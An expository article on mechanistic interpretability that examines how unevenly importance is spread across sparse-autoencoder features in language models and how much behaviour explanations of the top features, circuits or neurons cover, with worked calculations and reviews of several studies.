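# How unevenly importance is spread over a language model's features, and how much behavior an explanation of the top few covers

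## Features, importance and coverage

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers divide a network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions by altering the parts and observing what changes. Most of this work is now on large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Researchers often break a model's internal activity into units called features and explain them one at a time.

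A large model may have millions of features, so it matters how unevenly they contribute to its behavior. A patient team could explain the model if a few hundred features accounted for nearly all of its behavior. But if millions of obscure features together accounted for half of it, the team could spend years explaining features and still not know how the model would behave in an unusual case.

### Activations and features

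A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It does this in layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token and passes the list to the next layer. Each list is a vector, which marks a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers.

Researchers usually assume that certain directions in this space represent properties of the text. For example, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. A feature is a property that a model represents internally, in this case as a direction. Under this assumption, the activation vector at a token is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is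 present.

Nobody has a precise definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three candidates: any function of the input, any property that a human would recognize, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They wrote with the last one in mind but did not commit to it. The number of features in a model is therefore somewhat indeterminate, so claims about "the top 1% of features" should be treated with caution.

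A space of a thousand dimensions holds only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, models use these extra directions to store more features than they have dimensions, which causes some interference between features. The interference is low when features are sparse, that is, absent from most inputs, because sparse features rarely occur together.

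Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a tiny network with five features to represent in only two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, and at 90% it kept all five. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same toy network but makes all features equally important, and some features still go unrepresented if the network is too narrow for its data. So a property can be useful for predicting text and still be missing from a model.

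### How a sparse autoencoder works

Because of superposition, one neuron takes part in many features, so researchers have to look for features as directions in the model's activations rather than as individual neurons. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set.

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes one number for each of its units, or latents:

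fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + aᵢ)

Here eᵢ and aᵢ are learned weights, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero, so that a latent is either off or active to some positive degree. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from the latents that are on:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is the direction that belongs to latent i, and b is a constant vector. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, training adjusts all of these weights to make the following quantity small on average over a very large number of recorded activations:

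‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original vector and the copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the latents. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty, and a higher λ gives fewer active latents and a worse copy. The penalty includes the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction, because training could otherwise shrink every fᵢ and lengthen every dᵢ to match, which would push the penalty toward zero without changing the copy. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the k most active latents on each token.

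An SAE's dictionary is the set of latents it has learned. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. All of their dictionaries reproduced at least 65% of the variance of the activations. Reconstruction error is the part of the activations that a dictionary fails to reproduce.

A latent may or may not match a feature of the model. Many papers, including Anthropic's, use "feature" for both, while Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer "latent" for the units of the dictionary. The distinction matters here because the training objective above contains no term for the model's output. Training favors latents that help rebuild activations, and it takes a separate experiment to find out whether a latent affects what the model writes.

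### Importance

From here on, importance means how much a stated measure of the model's output changes when a unit is removed or replaced. An ablation sets a latent to zero or to its average value and runs the model again. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) describes interventions on activations as the standard way to estimate a feature's causal role. Ablating millions of latents one by one is slow, so researchers often use attribution, which estimates the same effect faster from gradients.

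Researchers need to state which measure of output they use, because there are many. A common one is the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Another is the model's preference for one answer over another. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence in which John asks to be alone, followed by "John feels", and measured how much the model favored "sad" over "happy". Of the two latents with the largest ablation effects, one responded to a wish for solitude and the other to expressions of sadness. When the researchers ranked latents by how strongly they were active, excluding those that fire at the start of any text, the solitude latent again came first. But the next two were for "be" in phrases like "want to be" and for the word "alone", which explain much less about how the model reached its answer.

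A latent can respond very selectively to one concept and still have little effect when ablated. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) compares ten latents that respond to personal names. The latent for "Sid" had the highest selectivity ratio, 321 to 1, but one of the smallest ablation effects. The latents for "Jane", "Tom" and "Mary" had the largest effects, with ratios between 9 and 19 to 1. Selectivity and effect had a correlation of −0.56 across the ten latents, though ten are too few to establish a general rule.

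So far this concerns single prompts. To say how important a latent is over a whole body of text, researchers average, and the average has a simple form:

average importance = share of tokens on which the latent is active × mean effect when active

This is exact if ablation means setting the latent to zero, because zeroing a latent that is already at zero changes nothing. (Setting it to its average value also disturbs the tokens on which it was off.)

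If one latent is active on 1% of tokens and ablating it raises the loss there by 0.01, its average importance is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. If another is active on one token in ten million and ablating it raises the loss there by 5, its average importance is 0.0000001 × 5, or 0.0000005. The common latent scores 200 times higher. But where each is active, ablating the common latent lowers the probability of the right token by only about 1%, while ablating the rare one divides that probability by roughly 150. Anyone who ranks latents by average importance will study the common one and probably never reach the rare one.

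In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, each feature has a sparsity, which sets how often it occurs, and a separate "importance", which weights the network's error in reproducing it. This "importance" is therefore closer to a feature's effect when active than to its average effect.

Averaging a latent's effects can also understate its importance, because positive and negative changes can cancel. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) ablated a latent for Arabic script in a small one-layer language model. In one of their examples, the model's predictions of the Arabic tokens got worse, but its prediction of the full stop got better. Averaging the absolute changes prevents this cancellation. The importances of separate latents also need not add up to the effect of removing them together. If two latents carry the same information, ablating either one alone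 may have almost no effect, while ablating both may have a large one.

### Heavy tails

Suppose that every feature has an importance, that these importances add up, and that the features are ranked from most to least important. The share of total importance left after the first hundred features then depends on how quickly importance decreases down the ranking. A distribution is heavy-tailed if a few items are very large while the many small ones still add up to a substantial share.

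A power law is the standard way to describe such a list. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, apply one to how often features occur, in a model of how dictionaries allocate their latents:

pᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α)

Here pᵢ is the share of inputs on which the i-th most common feature is present, and α is a positive number that sets the steepness. If all features had the same effect when active, their average importance would follow the same law.

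The sum of everything after the first n features is then approximately proportional to 1/(α·n^α). For α = 0.5 and n = 100 this gives 1/(0.5 × 10), or 0.2. The whole unlimited list adds up to about 2.61, so just under 8% remains. The same calculation for other values gives this:

| α | Left after the top 100 | Left after the top 10,000 | Features to explain before 1% is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.006% | about 60 |
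| 0.5 | 8% | 0.8% | about 5,900 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 38% | about 6 × 10¹⁹ |

The three curves look much alike over the first few features but differ greatly after that. To halve what remains, a researcher must explain twice as many features if α is 1, four times as many if α is 0.5, and 1,024 times as many if α is 0.1. Real models have a finite number of features, which helps a little. With α = 0.1, 47% is left after the top hundred if there are exactly a million features, compared with 60% if the list is unlimited.

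Nobody knows the true value of α, or whether a power law is the right shape. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) offer an indirect hint in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They propose that a model's knowledge and skills come in discrete chunks, which it learns in order of how often they are needed to predict the data, most often first. If that frequency follows a power law, the remaining loss of a model with room for n chunks should shrink as 1/n^α. The loss of language models does fall roughly as a power of their size, and two well-known measurements put the exponent at 0.07 and 0.34. If features are these chunks, the exponent is α, and between 17% and 70% of the total importance would lie outside the top hundred features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, who cite both measurements, rightly call this way of estimating α highly speculative.

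Peter and Søgaard (2025) took a more direct approach in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, counting how often latents fired in three dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. In the middle of the ranking, firing frequency fell approximately as a power law with an exponent between 1.00 and 1.20, which corresponds to an α between 0 and 0.2. Towards the end it fell faster than the law predicts. This suggests a heavy middle and a thin tail, but the measurement is weakest in the tail because the test text had only 100,000 tokens, and a latent that fires on one token in a million will usually not appear in a sample that small. The study also counted latents, which may not match features, and frequency is only one of the two factors in average importance.

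How unevenly ablation effects are spread can vary widely within a single model. *Dissecting Chronos* (2026) reports 392 ablations of single latents in Chronos, a network that forecasts time series, all of which made the forecasts worse. At a middle layer, the most important latent had 30.5 times the effect of the median one. At the last layer of the encoder, the ratio was 3.9 in one set of tests and 1.03, or nearly flat, in another. Chronos is not a language model, and the ratio of the largest effect to the median doesn't show what share of the total comes from small effects. Still, the result suggests that a network doesn't have a single importance curve.

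### Three meanings of "the long tail"

People discussing the long tail in interpretability often conflate rare features, weak features and rare behaviors. Evidence about one doesn't necessarily apply to the others.

A rare feature is active on very few inputs, whatever its effect when active. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models can recall facts about people of modest fame, including several of the paper's authors, whose names presumably make up far less than one token in a million. An analysis can easily leave out rare latents. Bricken and colleagues found that, of the 4,096 latents in the dictionary they studied most closely, 168 never fired on 100 million examples and 292 fired on fewer than one in a million. They left both groups out of their further analysis. They had some reason to exclude the second group, which had other odd properties and may have been an artifact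 of training, but a real rare feature could look much the same.

A weak feature has a small effect on a given output, however often it is active. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the premise that the vast majority of effects of earlier features on later ones are weak and unimportant, and looks for the exceptions. One is the effect of a feature that marks plural subjects, such as "dogs", on a later feature that helps to select a plural verb. This approach is sensible for explaining why the model writes "see" and not "sees". But the discarded effects may still matter together, since a thousand small effects in one direction can outweigh a single large one. Elhage and colleagues raise the possibility that a large number of rare and individually unimportant features matter a great deal collectively.

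A rare behavior is something the model does on very few inputs, such as giving a dangerous answer once in a million conversations. It need not involve any rare or weak feature. Several common, well-understood features might produce the dangerous answer when they occur in an unusual combination. A feature that fires once in ten million tokens, meanwhile, may be harmless and only help the model recall an obscure chemist.

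### Coverage

Coverage is the share of a model's behavior that the explained units account for, using a stated measure and stated inputs. In an early measurement, Bricken and colleagues replaced the activations of their model's single layer of neurons with the reconstruction from a dictionary of 4,096 latents. This did 21% as much damage as deleting the layer's contribution, so the dictionary recovered 79% of the layer's benefit. A dictionary with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%.

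The 94.5% figure includes the contribution of every latent that helps the reconstruction, whether or not anyone can say what it means, so it doesn't show that 94.5% of the layer has an explanation. Bricken and colleagues also warned that a fraction of the loss may be misleading, because they expected each further gain to require more and more features. In their results, using 32 times as many latents cut the unexplained part to about a quarter of its previous size.

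Measured coverage can depend as much on the choice of inputs as on the choice of measure. Sharkey and colleagues review a test in which researchers replaced the activations of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, with SAE reconstructions. The model's performance dropped by 10% when the SAEs had been trained on text for the specific task, and by 40% when they had been trained on the full range of text. The same review reports that SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat conversations had them. Researchers who tested the general-text SAEs only on general text could have reported high coverage and missed a behavior that is important for safety.

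The rare latent in the worked example shows how much a latent's importance can depend on the test set. In a test set of a million random tokens, it has only about a 10% chance of firing at all, so removing it from the dictionary would usually leave the score unchanged. In a test set made up of the tokens where it does fire, it would be 50,000 times as important as the common latent if the common latent is active on 1% of those tokens, and 500 times as important if the common latent is active on all of them.

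### Two opposed hopes

Peter and Søgaard infer from their power laws that a small subset of latents captures most of the important information. They wanted to reduce the compute needed to run dictionaries, but the idea is also attractive for safety. If most of a model's behavior passes through a manageable number of features, people can explain those features, monitor them while the model is in use, and treat the rest as detail.

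Elhage and colleagues had a more demanding goal. They hoped to find grounds for confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate, which is a claim about every feature, including those nobody has thought to look for. A method that lists all of a model's features could support that claim, but a list of only the most important ones could not if the features that cause such behavior are among those left out.

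AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* also warns about what an explanation of the top few features leaves out, but does not share the hope of listing it. The essay argues that much of a model's complexity exists to handle a long tail of edge cases, and that compressing the model to its core features loses those cases, which are essential for both performance and safety.

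## One task in GPT-2: how many features carry a behavior

Important features are easiest to count in a single task with one right answer. Indirect object identification is a common choice. Given "Mary and John went to the shop; John gave a drink to", a good model continues with "Mary". Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, measured how many latents take part in this task in GPT-2 small and how much of the network is needed to reproduce the behavior.

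Elimadi trained two copies of the released model on another billion tokens of web text. The standard model had ordinary training, while the robust model's training also included deliberately distorted inputs. The standard model chose the right name on 99.6% of 1,000 prompts.

### Attribution patching, step by step

The method needs two versions of each prompt. The clean prompt is the original sentence. The corrupted prompt, "John and Mary went to the shop; Mary gave a drink to", swaps the names so that the right answer becomes "John". The score, Y, is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", where a logit is the raw number a model gives a token before turning these numbers into probabilities. Y is high on the clean prompt and low on the corrupted one.

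To find one latent's contribution exactly, a researcher would run the model on the clean prompt, change that latent to the value it had on the corrupted prompt, and record how far Y falls. Attribution patching estimates this effect for all latents at once from the gradient, which is the rate at which Y changes when a latent's value changes slightly:

Aᵢ = Σₜ (∂Y/∂fᵢ,ₜ) × (clean fᵢ,ₜ − corrupted fᵢ,ₜ)

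Here fᵢ,ₜ is the value of latent i at token t, and the sum runs over the three names and the final token. If a latent has the value 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, and Y rises by 0.2 for each unit of the latent, its attribution is 0.2 × (3 − 1) = 0.4. A positive attribution means the latent pushed the model towards "Mary". The calculation needs one run on each prompt and one backward pass, which computes the gradients.

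GPT-2 has no sparse autoencoder inside it, so Elimadi inserted one without changing the model's output. Elimadi added the autoencoder's reconstruction to the activations and then subtracted the same values, treated as constants. The two cancel, but the gradient of Y can now be computed with respect to every latent. The autoencoder had 12,288 latents, about 32 of them active on an average token, and it reconstructed the activations entering block 8 of the model's 12 blocks.

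Elimadi then averaged each latent's attribution over the prompts and ranked the latents by absolute value, so that latents pushing towards "John" also counted. Adding up the attributions in ranked order and dividing by the total gives a cumulative attribution curve. The table shows how many latents it took to reach three points on that curve in the standard model. It includes a second task, Greater-Than, in which the model completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should favor endings above 32.

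| Task | Active latents | 50% of attribution | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 1,612 | 48 | 193 | 343 |
| Greater-Than | 563 | 14 | 54 | 90 |

On the first task, the top 48 latents, 3% of those active, carry half of the attribution, and the top 343 carry 90%. An average latent among the top 48 has about 130 times the attribution of an average latent among the last 1,269, which share the final 10%. If attribution fell in proportion to 1/rank, roughly as firing frequency did in Peter and Søgaard's dictionaries, the top 48 would carry 56% and the top 343 would carry 81%. Compared with that rule, the measured attribution is lower in the top 48, higher in the middle ranks and lower in the tail. In two more dictionaries, trained from different random starting points, the top 363 and 341 latents carry 90%, so the count is not specific to one dictionary.

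The 343 latents make up 90% of a total that includes only the latents of one dictionary at one layer and leaves out whatever passes through the dictionary's reconstruction error. This does not show that they explain 90% of the behavior, and Elimadi did not run the model with only those latents working. The averages also don't show whether the same latents matter on every prompt.

Elimadi ablated each of the 100 top-ranked latents separately and measured how much the model's whole next-token distribution changed. A latent at the 90th percentile had roughly 20 times the effect of the median one, so importance was very uneven even within the top 100.

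### Circuit size and the last few percent

One direct way to test coverage is to keep one part of the network working, disrupt the rest, and check whether the behavior survives. Elimadi ran this test on GPT-2's components rather than on latents. The network has 144 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 12 MLPs, which process each token separately. It also has 32,491 edges, each of which carries one component's output to another's input.

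Elimadi scored every edge with a refined form of attribution patching, kept the k edges with the largest absolute scores, and gave all the others their values from the corrupted prompt. The faithfulness of the resulting circuit is

F(k) = [Y(circuit) − Y(corrupted)] / [Y(clean) − Y(corrupted)]

A circuit that behaves like the full model on the corrupted prompt scores 0, and one that fully restores the original behavior scores 1. The standard model gave these results for indirect object identification:

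| Edges kept | Share of all edges | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.1% | −1.08 |
| 128 | 0.4% | 0.13 |
| 512 | 1.6% | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 3% | 0.87 |
| 4,000 | 12% | 0.90 |
| 8,000 | 25% | 0.91 |
| 16,000 | 49% | 0.98 |
| 32,491 | 100% | 1.00 |

Keeping 1,000 edges, about 3% of the total, is enough for 85% faithfulness. Reaching 90% takes 4,000 edges, and reaching 95% takes somewhere between 8,000 and 16,000, or up to half of the total. The last figure is a range because Elimadi tested a fixed list of sizes.

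A long tail of small effects only partly explains why so many edges are needed. If the ranking were accurate and the effects simply added up, each batch of edges would add less per edge than the batch before it. But the 7,000 edges after the first 1,000 added 4 percentage points, and the next 8,000 added 7.

The ranking probably causes some of the plateau. It orders edges by absolute value, so the circuit includes edges that work against the right answer as well as edges that support it, and their effects offset each other. Elimadi suggests this is the likely reason very small circuits score below zero. The Greater-Than results support this explanation, since faithfulness rose to 0.94 with 2,000 edges and then fell to 0.87 with 4,000. The edge scores also become less reliable further down the ranking, where a small error in an estimate can be as large as the effect.

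A better search might therefore find a circuit much smaller than the 16,000 edges this method needed. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) compared ranking units by attribution with learning directly which units to keep. In that paper's models, the learned approach found much smaller circuits at every level of performance tested.

Greater-Than takes fewer edges to reach fairly high faithfulness, but similarly many to pass 95%. Its first 128 edges gave 88% faithfulness, and the first circuit to pass 95% had 8,000 edges.

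### Subject-verb agreement in latents and in neurons

How many units a behavior needs also depends on what the researcher counts as a unit. Subject-verb agreement is a useful test case because two groups have studied it with the same sentences. The model must continue "The parents" with "are", not "is". It must also choose the right verb form after harder openings such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the subject is singular but the nearest noun is plural.

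Marks, Rager and colleagues studied this task in Pythia-70M, an open 70-million-parameter model, in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They trained dictionaries on the attention output, the MLP output and the running total of activations in every layer. Each node of their circuits was either one latent at one token position or the reconstruction error at one place in the network. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance. When they used neurons as nodes instead, they needed about 1,500 to account for half of the model's performance.

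This early result raised hopes that a short list of features would be enough, but two choices in the test helped the circuits. Marks and colleagues left the first layers intact, because the units there mostly respond to particular words, which differed between the sentences used to find the circuit and those used to test it. They also let the circuits include reconstruction errors, which have no interpretation. Removing the errors of the running total severely reduced the performance that any circuit could reach. For a case study of agreement across a relative clause, they raised the threshold until the circuit was small enough to annotate by hand. It had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, so it covers only about a fifth of the behavior. The annotated circuit shows a sensible algorithm, in which some latents detect the number of the subject and others carry it past the clause to the verb.

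*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later found that earlier comparisons had overstated how many neurons a circuit needs. An MLP computes a long list of neuron activations, each passed through a nonlinear function, and then mixes them into a shorter output vector. The earlier comparisons had counted the entries of that output vector as neurons. Counting the activations before mixing instead made circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, about 100 times smaller.

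A better attribution method, RelP, closed the remaining gap between neurons and latents. It treats every nonlinear step in the network as a linear one fixed at the current input, so total attribution stays the same from layer to layer. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness on sentences not used to select them, and ablating them removed nearly all of the behavior. About 100 were enough to control the model's choice of verb. Llama has more than 100 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M, so a larger model doesn't necessarily need a larger circuit for a simple task.

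The nodes in this test were only MLP neurons, so the attention layers kept working normally. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges between them to pass 80% faithfulness. A short list of units can therefore involve a very large number of interactions, which separate explanations of each unit would not describe.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of Llama answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons above their attribution threshold and picked 23 with especially clear descriptions. These formed six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. These 23 neurons clearly matter, but they are 9% of those above the threshold. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive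 circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### How the counts can mislead

Elimadi summed each latent's attributions over token positions and averaged them over prompts before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative attributions could cancel, which could affect the latent counts. A latent that helped on half of the prompts and hurt equally on the other half would rank at the bottom.

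Gradients can also give the wrong size for an effect. Suppose that Y rises by 1 as a latent goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, and that the latent is currently at 4. Setting it to zero would lower Y by 1. But the gradient at 4 is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect at all. Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the gradient at N points on the way from the replacement value r to the clean value c:

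A = (c − r) × (1/N) Σₙ ∂Y/∂f, taken at f = r + (n/N)(c − r)

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first quarter of the path and 0 over the rest. The average slope is ¼, and multiplying it by the distance of 4 gives the correct effect of 1.

Marks and colleagues used ten points and checked both methods against real interventions on 30 inputs. Plain attribution patching was generally accurate, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early layers, where integrated gradients did much better. Elimadi used the plain method for the latent counts and integrated gradients for the edges. The latents came from a late layer, where the plain method did well in Pythia, but nobody has shown that it does in GPT-2.

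*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) used three attribution methods to rank 116 latents of GPT-2 small by their importance for judging whether a film review is positive. The correlations between the three rankings ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. The researchers then changed each latent and measured how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" shifted. The best correlation between a ranking and the size of these effects was only 0.28.

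The comparison is too harsh on the attributions, because they explain the output of a small classifier that Xie and Al-Moubayed trained on the latents, while the interventions measure effects on GPT-2's own predictions. A latent could matter to only one of them. Even so, the result shows that several attribution methods can agree without being right about the model.

Real ablations have their own problem, self-repair. When a component is removed, later components can change their output and make up for part of its missing effect. Elimadi cites earlier research that found two causes. Networks rescale their activations between layers, so removing one contribution makes the others larger. Some components also normally cancel part of an earlier component's output, and they cancel less when that earlier component is removed.

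Suppose attention head A adds 2 to Y, and head B adds nothing while A is working but adds 1.5 when A is missing. Ablating A lowers Y by only 0.5, and ablating B alone has no effect, but ablating both lowers Y by 2. A ranking based on single ablations would understate A and miss B. If the behavior were dangerous, disabling A would leave three-quarters of it in place. Elimadi looked for such backups by ablating the main components first and then testing what remained. Even with the backups added, the resulting sets of 10 to 14 heads and MLPs stayed far below 85% faithfulness.

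Faithfulness also depends on the value that replaces a disrupted unit. Elimadi's corrupted prompts remove information and also supply evidence for the wrong name. If the model favors "John" on the corrupted prompt about as strongly as it favors "Mary" on the clean one, a circuit with no preference has a faithfulness of 0.5, and a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.85 has only 70% of the original preference.

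Marks and colleagues instead used each unit's average over the task's sentences. That average still contains whatever those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next, so the circuit doesn't have to supply it. Gao and colleagues averaged over the model's general training text, which removes most of this help, but they still consider averages an imperfect test of faithfulness. Zero is the simplest replacement, but it can put the network in a state it never reaches on real text. Arora and colleagues repeated part of their comparison with zeros, and neurons before mixing again gave the smallest circuits. The methods ranked in the same order, but faithfulness scores of 85% from two studies aren't equivalent if the studies used different replacement values.

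### Training that concentrates importance

These counts describe models that were not trained to be easy to explain. A different kind of training might produce a shorter list of important units. Elimadi's robust model, which was trained adversarially, is one test of this. In adversarial training, a search procedure looks for the small distortion of the input that hurts the model most, and the model learns to predict well despite it. In the main comparison, half of the training objective came from distorted inputs. The robust model was still just as good at indirect object identification, with 99.4% accuracy.

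On the same prompts, the robust model had 1,196 active latents, compared with 1,612 in the standard model, and 276 accounted for 90% of the attribution, compared with 343. Importance was no more concentrated in the robust model, however, because those 276 were 23% of its active latents, compared with 21% in the standard model. The counts were also lower for Greater-Than, but the robust model was worse at that task, so it may have needed fewer latents because it was doing less.

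The difference in circuit size looks larger. The robust model reached 90% faithfulness with 1,000 edges and 95% with 2,000, while the standard model needed 4,000 and 16,000. All six models that Elimadi trained adversarially on this text first reached 95% at 2,000 edges, as did another trained on a different collection of web text. But the gap at 95% is eightfold only if we count the first time a circuit reaches that level. The main robust model scored 97% with 2,000 edges, fell to 92% with 4,000 and recovered to 98% with 8,000. If the circuit has to stay above 95% as edges are added, the robust model needs 8,000 and the gap shrinks to a factor of two. Elimadi also measured each model only once, on 200 prompts, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, though its direction is consistent.

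Gao and colleagues at OpenAI took a more drastic approach and trained models in which nearly all the weights are zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights, about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many units. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

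In one task the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Replacing every node outside the circuit with its average value left the model's performance intact, and ablating the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance.

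The researchers used their explanation of another circuit, made up of a few important units, to predict an error on unusual inputs before they had seen it. To detect whether a list is nested inside another, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. That average should become too weak if the list is very long, and the full model did close long nested lists incorrectly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

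The predictions worked because the behavior was simple and the circuit was nearly complete. The components of the bracket circuit also have hundreds of connections to the rest of the network that play no part in this task. Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance. In their more complex circuits, some concepts are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions.

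Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable systems. As one alternative, they propose training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned translations between the activations of the two. In early trials, changing a single unit in the sparse model and translating the change moved the ordinary model's choice of quotation mark in the expected direction. They suggest applying this to narrow sets of inputs that matter for safety, such as those involving deception or refusal, because covering everything a leading model does would take too much computation.

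## Many prompts: few units matter each time, but not the same ones

Elimadi's 343 latents come from scores averaged over many prompts with the same kind of sentence, and an average doesn't show whether the same latents mattered for every prompt. If each prompt depends on 100 units, 1,000 prompts might all depend on the same 100, or each on a different 100, for a total of 100,000. An explanation of the whole model has to cover every unit that any prompt depends on, and there may be many of these even if each prompt depends on only a few.

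### How often the same units recur

Li and Subramani measured how much these lists overlap in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). They gave five open models, with between 2.6 and 4 billion parameters, 1,000 prompts from each of six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects in a passage, and an easier and a harder set of school science questions. For each prompt, they scored every unit with EAP-IG, a form of attribution patching that uses integrated gradients, and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units, and once with single MLP neurons.

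A task's consensus circuit, S_P, contains every unit that appears in at least a share P of the prompts' circuits. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the consensus circuit:

Reuse@P = (1/n) Σᵢ |S_P ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

Here Cᵢ is the circuit for prompt i, n is the number of prompts, and vertical bars denote the number of units in a set. Suppose three prompts have the circuits {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, E, F}. With P at 50%, the consensus circuit is {A, B}. Its units make up two-thirds of each of the first two circuits and one-third of the third, so reuse is 56%. The union of the three circuits already has six units, twice as many as any single circuit.

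When a component had to appear in 50% of the circuits to count as reused, median reuse across the models and tasks was 88.6% for attention heads and MLP blocks and 3.9% for neurons. Neuron reuse fell below 2% when the threshold was 75% and was effectively zero at 85%.

The high figure for heads and blocks partly reflects how few MLP blocks there are. Gemma 2 2B, one of the five models, has 208 attention heads but only 26 MLP blocks, and each prompt's circuit consists of 24 heads or blocks. On addition prompts, an average of 23.7 of those 24 were MLP blocks. Any two lists of 24 blocks drawn from the same 26 must share at least 22. Each block also contains 9,216 neurons, so even a stable list of blocks provides only a small part of an explanation.

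### Counting the union in Gemma 2 2B

Gemma 2 2B has 239,616 MLP neurons, and the circuit for one prompt contains about 23,960 of them, or 10%. For addition, 851 neurons appear in at least half of the 1,000 circuits. Even if one prompt's circuit included all 851, they would make up only 3.6% of it.

Li and Subramani did not count how many different neurons appear in at least one circuit, but we can calculate a minimum from their figures. The remaining 23,110 or so places in each circuit go to neurons that each appear in fewer than half of the circuits, so filling those places takes more than twice as many neurons, or at least 46,200. Together with the neurons that fill the other places, at least 47,000 different neurons, a fifth of those in the model, are in the top 10% on at least one addition problem.

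How fast the union grows depends on how evenly the rest of each circuit is spread over the neurons outside the consensus set. The table gives two extremes, assuming that all 851 consensus neurons are in every circuit and that the rest of each circuit is drawn independently for each prompt. In the narrow case, only some of the other neurons ever appear, each in just under half of the circuits. In the even case, all the other neurons in the model are equally likely to appear.

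| Addition prompts | Neurons in the union, narrow case | Neurons in the union, even case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| 2 | 36,000 | 45,000 |
| 10 | 47,000 | 153,000 |
| 100 | 47,000 | 239,600 |

The real pattern must fall between these two cases. If use were spread evenly across neurons, a hundred addition problems would involve nearly every neuron in the model, even though each problem used only a tenth of them.

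Many of the 23,960 neurons in the top 10% probably have tiny effects, so random errors in the scores could easily move them in and out of the list. But the strongest neurons also change a great deal from prompt to prompt. If the quota is only the top 1%, a prompt's circuit has about 2,400 neurons, and at most 348 of them (15%) are in the consensus circuit for addition, compared with 3.6% at the 10% quota. The size of the consensus circuit also varies widely between tasks. At the 10% quota, it has 6,874 neurons for the questions about colors and only 173 for the harder science questions, which have less in common with one another.

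Li and Subramani report an average reuse of 9.4% for Gemma's neurons over the six tasks, which is probably too high. The average consensus circuit in that experiment has 2,242 neurons, which is 9.4% of a prompt's circuit. Reuse could equal that ratio only if every prompt used every consensus neuron, but consensus circuits shrink by a factor of five to ten when P rises from 50% to 75%. By their formula, reuse should be between 5% and 8%. The lower figure strengthens their conclusion, because it means that neurons recur even less often.

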